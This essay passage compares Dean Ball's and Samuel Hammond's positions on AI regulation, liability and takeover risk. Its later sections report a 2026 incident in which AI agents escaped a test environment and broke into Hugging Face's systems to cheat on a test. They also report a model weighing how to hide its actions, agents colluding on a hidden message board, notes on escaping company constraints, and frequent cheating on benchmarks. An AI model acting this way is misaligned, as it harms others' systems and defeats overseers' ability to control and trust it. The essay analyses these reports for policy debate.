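Ball answered the point about sandwiches by saying that inspectors check the restaurant, not the computers it uses to order ham. He thinks regulators should treat AI like computers, as a general tool, and focus on particular uses. He argued that an agency with authority over the tool would attract every industry that AI threatens. He imagined a panel of union representatives and other interested parties voting on a safe, useful model that would displace some workers, and thought they might block it.

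He added that agencies are hard to change once people depend on them. The FDA tests drugs on large groups because its founders assumed that a disease works in much the same way in everyone. Cancers differ between patients and may need different treatments, but the people who run large trials have an interest in keeping the trials.

Tegmark agreed that a panel might block good technology for the wrong reasons. He said he would be happy to start with one light rule, under which a company must make a good quantitative case before launch that its system won't overthrow the American government. Ball doubted that any leading laboratory would launch a system that would do that. But he had already said he would be open, depending on the details, to asking laboratories for guarantees based on tests of their models, which put him much closer to Tegmark on this point than the debate's title suggests.

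### Who pays if everyone is dead?

Ball would rely first on the courts. If a company recklessly releases a dangerous model, the people it harms can sue. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if humanity were extinct, and Ball conceded that in that case liability law "does not help you".

His concession covered more than extinction. He imagined a pandemic that someone made with an AI model and that did $100 trillion of damage. A lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the loss uncompensated. The threat of that lawsuit is also too weak beforehand. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, and a precaution would lower the chance of the pandemic by one in 1,000:

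Expected benefit to the public: 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

Expected saving for the company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the precaution costs $10 billion, the public should want it even though the company's shareholders shouldn't. Ball accepted that government has a proper role in such cases. To guard against biological weapons, he prefers checks in the physical world to rules about models. While in the White House, he worked on a policy that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA to see whether the customer might be making a virus. That screening would hinder a misaligned AI as well as a terrorist, but only if the AI's plan required a virus.

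Ball expected general safety standards for language models to develop over the next decade or longer, as people gained experience and courts dealt with the harms. He answered "Maybe. Yes" when Tegmark asked whether the standards might come after superintelligence.

Someone who thought the first superintelligence might well take over couldn't accept that schedule, so here Ball's policy does depend on his belief that a takeover would fail. Tegmark answered that a country can learn road safety from car crashes, but that superintelligence is like nuclear weapons, whose safety can't be learned from a nuclear war.

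### What Ball would require of the laboratories

According to Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview, Ball supports laws that make laboratories publish how they manage serious risks, and laws that protect whistleblowers. He also wants companies to describe how they intend each model to behave and how often it behaves that way. Ball can favour compulsory disclosure while opposing compulsory standards because a government can force a company to publish its safety plan without ruling on whether the plan is good.

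He models his proposal for outside checks on bank supervision. The government would charter and audit private bodies, which would examine a company's practices and tell it what needed attention. He thinks this would suit AI better than the kind of approval required for drugs, because AI products change all the time.

Hammond also wants disclosure and outside scrutiny, but he has been more willing to require laboratories to test their models and to give the government a direct role in the work.

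| Question | Hammond | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies should the rules cover? | Those that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power (2024) | Those that spend more than a set amount on research and development (2025) |
| What should they have to do? | Test the model for safety and disclose information about it (2024) | Publish how they manage risks and how they intend their models to behave, and protect whistleblowers (2025) |
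| Who should check? | In 2023, the government, which would host the riskiest training runs. In 2025 he asked for "more rigorous oversight" | Private bodies that the government charters and audits (2025) |

The first row matters because Ball expects thresholds based on computing power to become outdated. Suppose the law covers training runs above $100 million, and a company with a research budget of $3 billion learns to train an equally powerful model for $60 million. The model would fall outside the law, but a rule based on research spending would still cover the company. Companies also track that spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and they are more inclined to overstate it than to hide it. Neither rule would cover a small team that spent a few million dollars making a powerful open model more dangerous.

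Ball favours these measures because they would help in almost any future, so his support isn't evidence that he fears a takeover. The same technical work might stop a model from encouraging a suicidal teenager and from helping a terrorist with a virus. According to the interview summary, his worry about acting too early is almost the reverse of Tegmark's. He fears that governments will focus on rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, and will choose rules that make that problem worse.

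### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ball's clearest change of position concerns two California bills. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. In 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Wiblin says in his introduction to the interview that, between the two bills, Ball had been impressed by the abilities of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

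Ball did respond to evidence, but that evidence was about how capable AI was becoming, not whether it had acquired goals of its own. The two bills also differed enough that someone whose views hadn't changed could have opposed the first and supported the second, since SB 53 requires much of what Ball says would be useful in any case. So the episode shows that he came to think stronger AI justified some law, but it is weak evidence about his fear of misalignment.

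Ball still didn't accept government review after models became more capable. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic's report on the hacking abilities of Mythos, President Trump signed an executive order on AI with a 30-day review period. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes Ball as "fairly confident this is a mistake". The order surprised Ball, who called it a fairly major win for the people in the administration who worried about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side.

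### Did he change his mind about misalignment in 2026?

Ball reportedly wrote in 2026 that AI presents catastrophic risks. He also reportedly wrote that alignment might become a more central issue for him again, depending on how well it seems to work for widely deployed systems that are smarter than people. Both remarks circulate as short quotations without their dates or context. Some readers take them as a large change of mind, while others think he means disasters that kill some people or cost a lot of money.

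In the debate with Tegmark, Ball used "catastrophic" for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and contrasted those dangers with extinction, for which he saw much less evidence. The first remark is therefore compatible with everything he said in 2025. The second is about misalignment, but it is conditional and doesn't mention a takeover.

A signed essay from August 2026 is better evidence. Ball was at OpenAI by then. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that people have good reason to worry about a superintelligence "untethered" from human control, because of what it could do to political and economic institutions "and indeed, our lives". He had deaths in mind as well as damage to institutions.

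He also wrote that it would be wrong to pretend that decentralisation solves every problem. In 2024 he had relied on there being many AI systems with many owners, but he now allowed that serious risks could remain even under those conditions.

Ball still ranked his worries in the same order, however. The essay calls concentrated power the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. It allows collective action against a "small but serious" category of dangers, but says that action should be as narrow and modest as possible. Ball gave no new figure for the probability of a deadly takeover, and he could find superintelligence concerning while still putting that probability at 0.01 percent.

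### After Hugging Face

The essay appeared a month after the event that most obviously tested these views. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test, though nobody had told them to. By mid-August, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported models that escaped containment.

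Ball wrote that the incident showed agents can act beyond their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators didn't foresee or authorise. His description is accurate but mild, and it appeared on the blog of the company responsible, although he was giving his own views. He used the incident as an example of a danger that doesn't begin with a malicious person, even though an employee might be expected to play it down.

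Hammond's response is known only second-hand, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post by a writer who takes AI risk very seriously. According to the post, Hammond distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as this one did, from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

The distinction is useful because OpenAI's agents got into another company's computers to get the answers to a test, not to escape OpenAI's control. The distinction also fits Hammond's 2025 prediction of rogue incidents that a country could survive.

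But the two categories may not stay far apart. According to the blog post, people should call the attack misalignment, because misalignment was always likely to look like a system pursuing its task too hard. The post also describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's Mythos found the answers to a test, and researchers reading signals inside the model saw it considering how to hide what it had done.

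There are also signs of the other half of Hammond's definition. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's internal constraints. It was unclear whether the notes were related to the Hugging Face attack.

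FAI's own site carried a more alarmed response than either man's. FAI's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) says Goethe's poem of the same name "captures the current state of AI alignment". In the poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. When he chops it in two, both halves carry water and the room floods twice as fast.

The comparison is good because the broom does exactly what the apprentice asked and is neither alive nor hostile. In the poem, though, the sorcerer comes home and stops the broom, and AI companies have no one who can do that for them. Like the Arena essay on the same site, the commentary doesn't commit FAI as an organisation to its writer's views.

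The commentary also reports that OpenAI's agents had been colluding on a hidden message board since early May. This is a problem for Hammond and Ball, who have both found the large number of AI systems reassuring, because many agents offer little protection if they secretly work together. But these agents all belonged to one company, so the episode doesn't show that a bank's AI would side with an attacking AI built by somebody else.

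#### How much should the incident change anyone's mind?

Ball could say that the Hugging Face incident went roughly as he would expect, since the damage was limited, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaws, and everyone learned something. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replies to people who found the small damage reassuring that the first rain from the edge of a hurricane is also light, and that it would be a mistake to conclude the hurricane will be mild. Which view is better depends on whether later systems will do more harm when they fail, and Ball himself expects them to be far more capable.

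The attack is a clearer problem for Ball's argument that people would notice. According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its models had done until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the break-in. The disclosure laws Ball supports can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed. His case for protecting whistleblowers looks stronger, because an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

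The event was not isolated. CNAS cites METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, which found that at least one in six successes by leading models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Ball can still expect the market to push companies to fix this, because customers dislike being cheated. But by the end of 2023 he had judged alignment to be on track for the coming years, and two and a half years later the best models still cheated often.

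### The pauses

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described a narrower pause at Anthropic. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

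Some of the new caution came from Ball's colleagues. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard.

No statement by Ball or Hammond on these pauses, or on Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, has been found, but that shows little because both men say a good deal on social media and podcasts. Ball could support a voluntary pause without contradicting himself, since it needs no legal definition of superintelligence and creates neither a licensing agency nor a monopoly. It wouldn't remove his other worry, which he raised with Tegmark, that America would be slowing itself down while other countries carried on.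 This problem is greater for Hammond, because he wants America to do "whatever it takes" to stay ahead.

### The evidence they have asked for

Ball has said several times what would change his mind. In the debate he wanted persuasive evidence of the mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. In *2023* he wrote that he would support a ban if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering almost at once. His reported remark adds a third test, which is how well alignment works in widely used systems that are smarter than people.

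The first of these is hard for anyone to meet. If a critic describes one route to a takeover, Ball can pick out its least likely step, and if the critic describes none, they have offered no mechanism. The third is easier to meet, but people would learn that alignment had failed in such systems only after handing them a great deal of work. Ball can wait for that result because he expects people to survive it, so the test is reasonable only for somebody who already agrees with him about the obstacles to a takeover.

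In 2023 Hammond hoped that the sealed government facility he proposed would catch any unfriendly AI and provide the evidence to shut down AI development if necessary. Three years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped before anyone caught them, and by his own distinction they were misbehaving rather than rogue. His definition of a rogue AI is more precise than any of Ball's tests, but an AI that met it would already be out of its owners' control.
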